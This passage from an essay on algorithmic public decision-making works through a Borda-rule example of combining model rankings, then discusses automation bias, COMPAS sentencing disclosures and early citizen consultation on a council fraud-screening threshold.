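The system combined the rankings with the Borda rule. For example, if five models rank a pantry, a shelter and a school club, each option gets two points for every first place, one for every second place and none for last place.

| | Three models | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Pantry | Shelter |
| Second choice | Shelter | School club |
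| Last choice | School club | Pantry |

The shelter gets the food with seven points, against six for the pantry and two for the club, although three of the five models prefer the pantry to the shelter. If the club, which no model ranks first, weren't on the list, the pantry would win by three points to two.

Lee and colleagues had good technical reasons for choosing the Borda rule: it is fairly simple and works well when estimates of people's preferences contain errors. But it also favours a broadly acceptable option over one that a majority prefers. The charity could instead have added up the strength of everyone's preferences, or tried to protect whoever would be least satisfied. Somebody must also decide whether to give equal influence to each person or to each stakeholder group. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) used models of 18 of the participants to test whether a computer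 can learn a rule for combining preferences from examples. This method could help reveal the rule a decision-maker already follows, but it couldn't show which rule the charity ought to use.

### When a visible choice changes nothing

The official may accept whatever the AI suggests. Mulligan and Bamberger describe research on radiologists who used software to read mammograms. The radiologists looked carefully at the scans the software marked as suspicious and caught many of its false alarms, but they rarely checked the scans it marked as normal, so they missed nearly all the cancers it had missed. An official who gets a flag with a recommended threshold may likewise look for mistakes in the figures without asking whether another threshold would be better.

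She may also not realise that she is designing anything. *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, a Dutch doctoral thesis (Nouws, 2026), argues that public servants underestimate their influence on these systems as long as they don't see themselves as designers. The council could test for this problem by giving some officials the flag without a recommendation. If they chose differently from officials who saw one, the recommendation would be strongly influencing decisions.

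Disclosure can also shift blame to people who have no power over the choice. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, provided they received written warnings. The warnings covered the model's secrecy, the lack of validation on Wisconsin's population, and concerns that the model disproportionately rated minority offenders as high-risk. Mulligan and Bamberger doubt that judges have the expertise to use such information. A judge also can't change the model, but the state can point to the warnings if her sentence turns out to be unjust.

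The humanities-grant ruling held officials responsible for a definition that they had left to ChatGPT but could have written themselves. A judge using a product that is closed to inspection and change can only give its score less weight. Fourie and colleagues argue that disclosure supports a policy's legitimacy only if control, checking, accountability and fairness are already in place. When the council publishes its threshold, it should therefore name a body that can change the threshold and must answer complaints about it.

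Consultation often comes too late. *Designing for Proactive Accountability* (Katzman, Green and Dillahunt, 2026), a study of Detroit's food sovereignty movement, observes that technology is often governed from the top down and in reaction to problems. This leaves marginalised communities little power to address harms until after they occur. Suppose the council signs a five-year contract for a fraud tool and then asks benefit recipients what they think. Recipients might persuade the council to raise the threshold, but cancelling would now mean paying for a tool it doesn't use. The contract may also forbid independent tests.

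*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a way for citizens to take part before a formula allocates the money. A committee of citizens defines the kinds of impact that projects should have, and those categories become parameters in the formula, so nobody has to reopen a finished allocation to include the citizens' views.

Early consultation is harder when people can't yet picture the tool, so the council could consult them twice. Before inviting bids, it could ask whether to screen claims by computer at all, while it can still drop the idea without paying a supplier. If it goes ahead, it should require a contract that lets it test the tool and publish and change the threshold. It could then use a prototype to show benefit recipients which claimants would get a visit at each setting, and let the committee hear their objections before choosing a setting.
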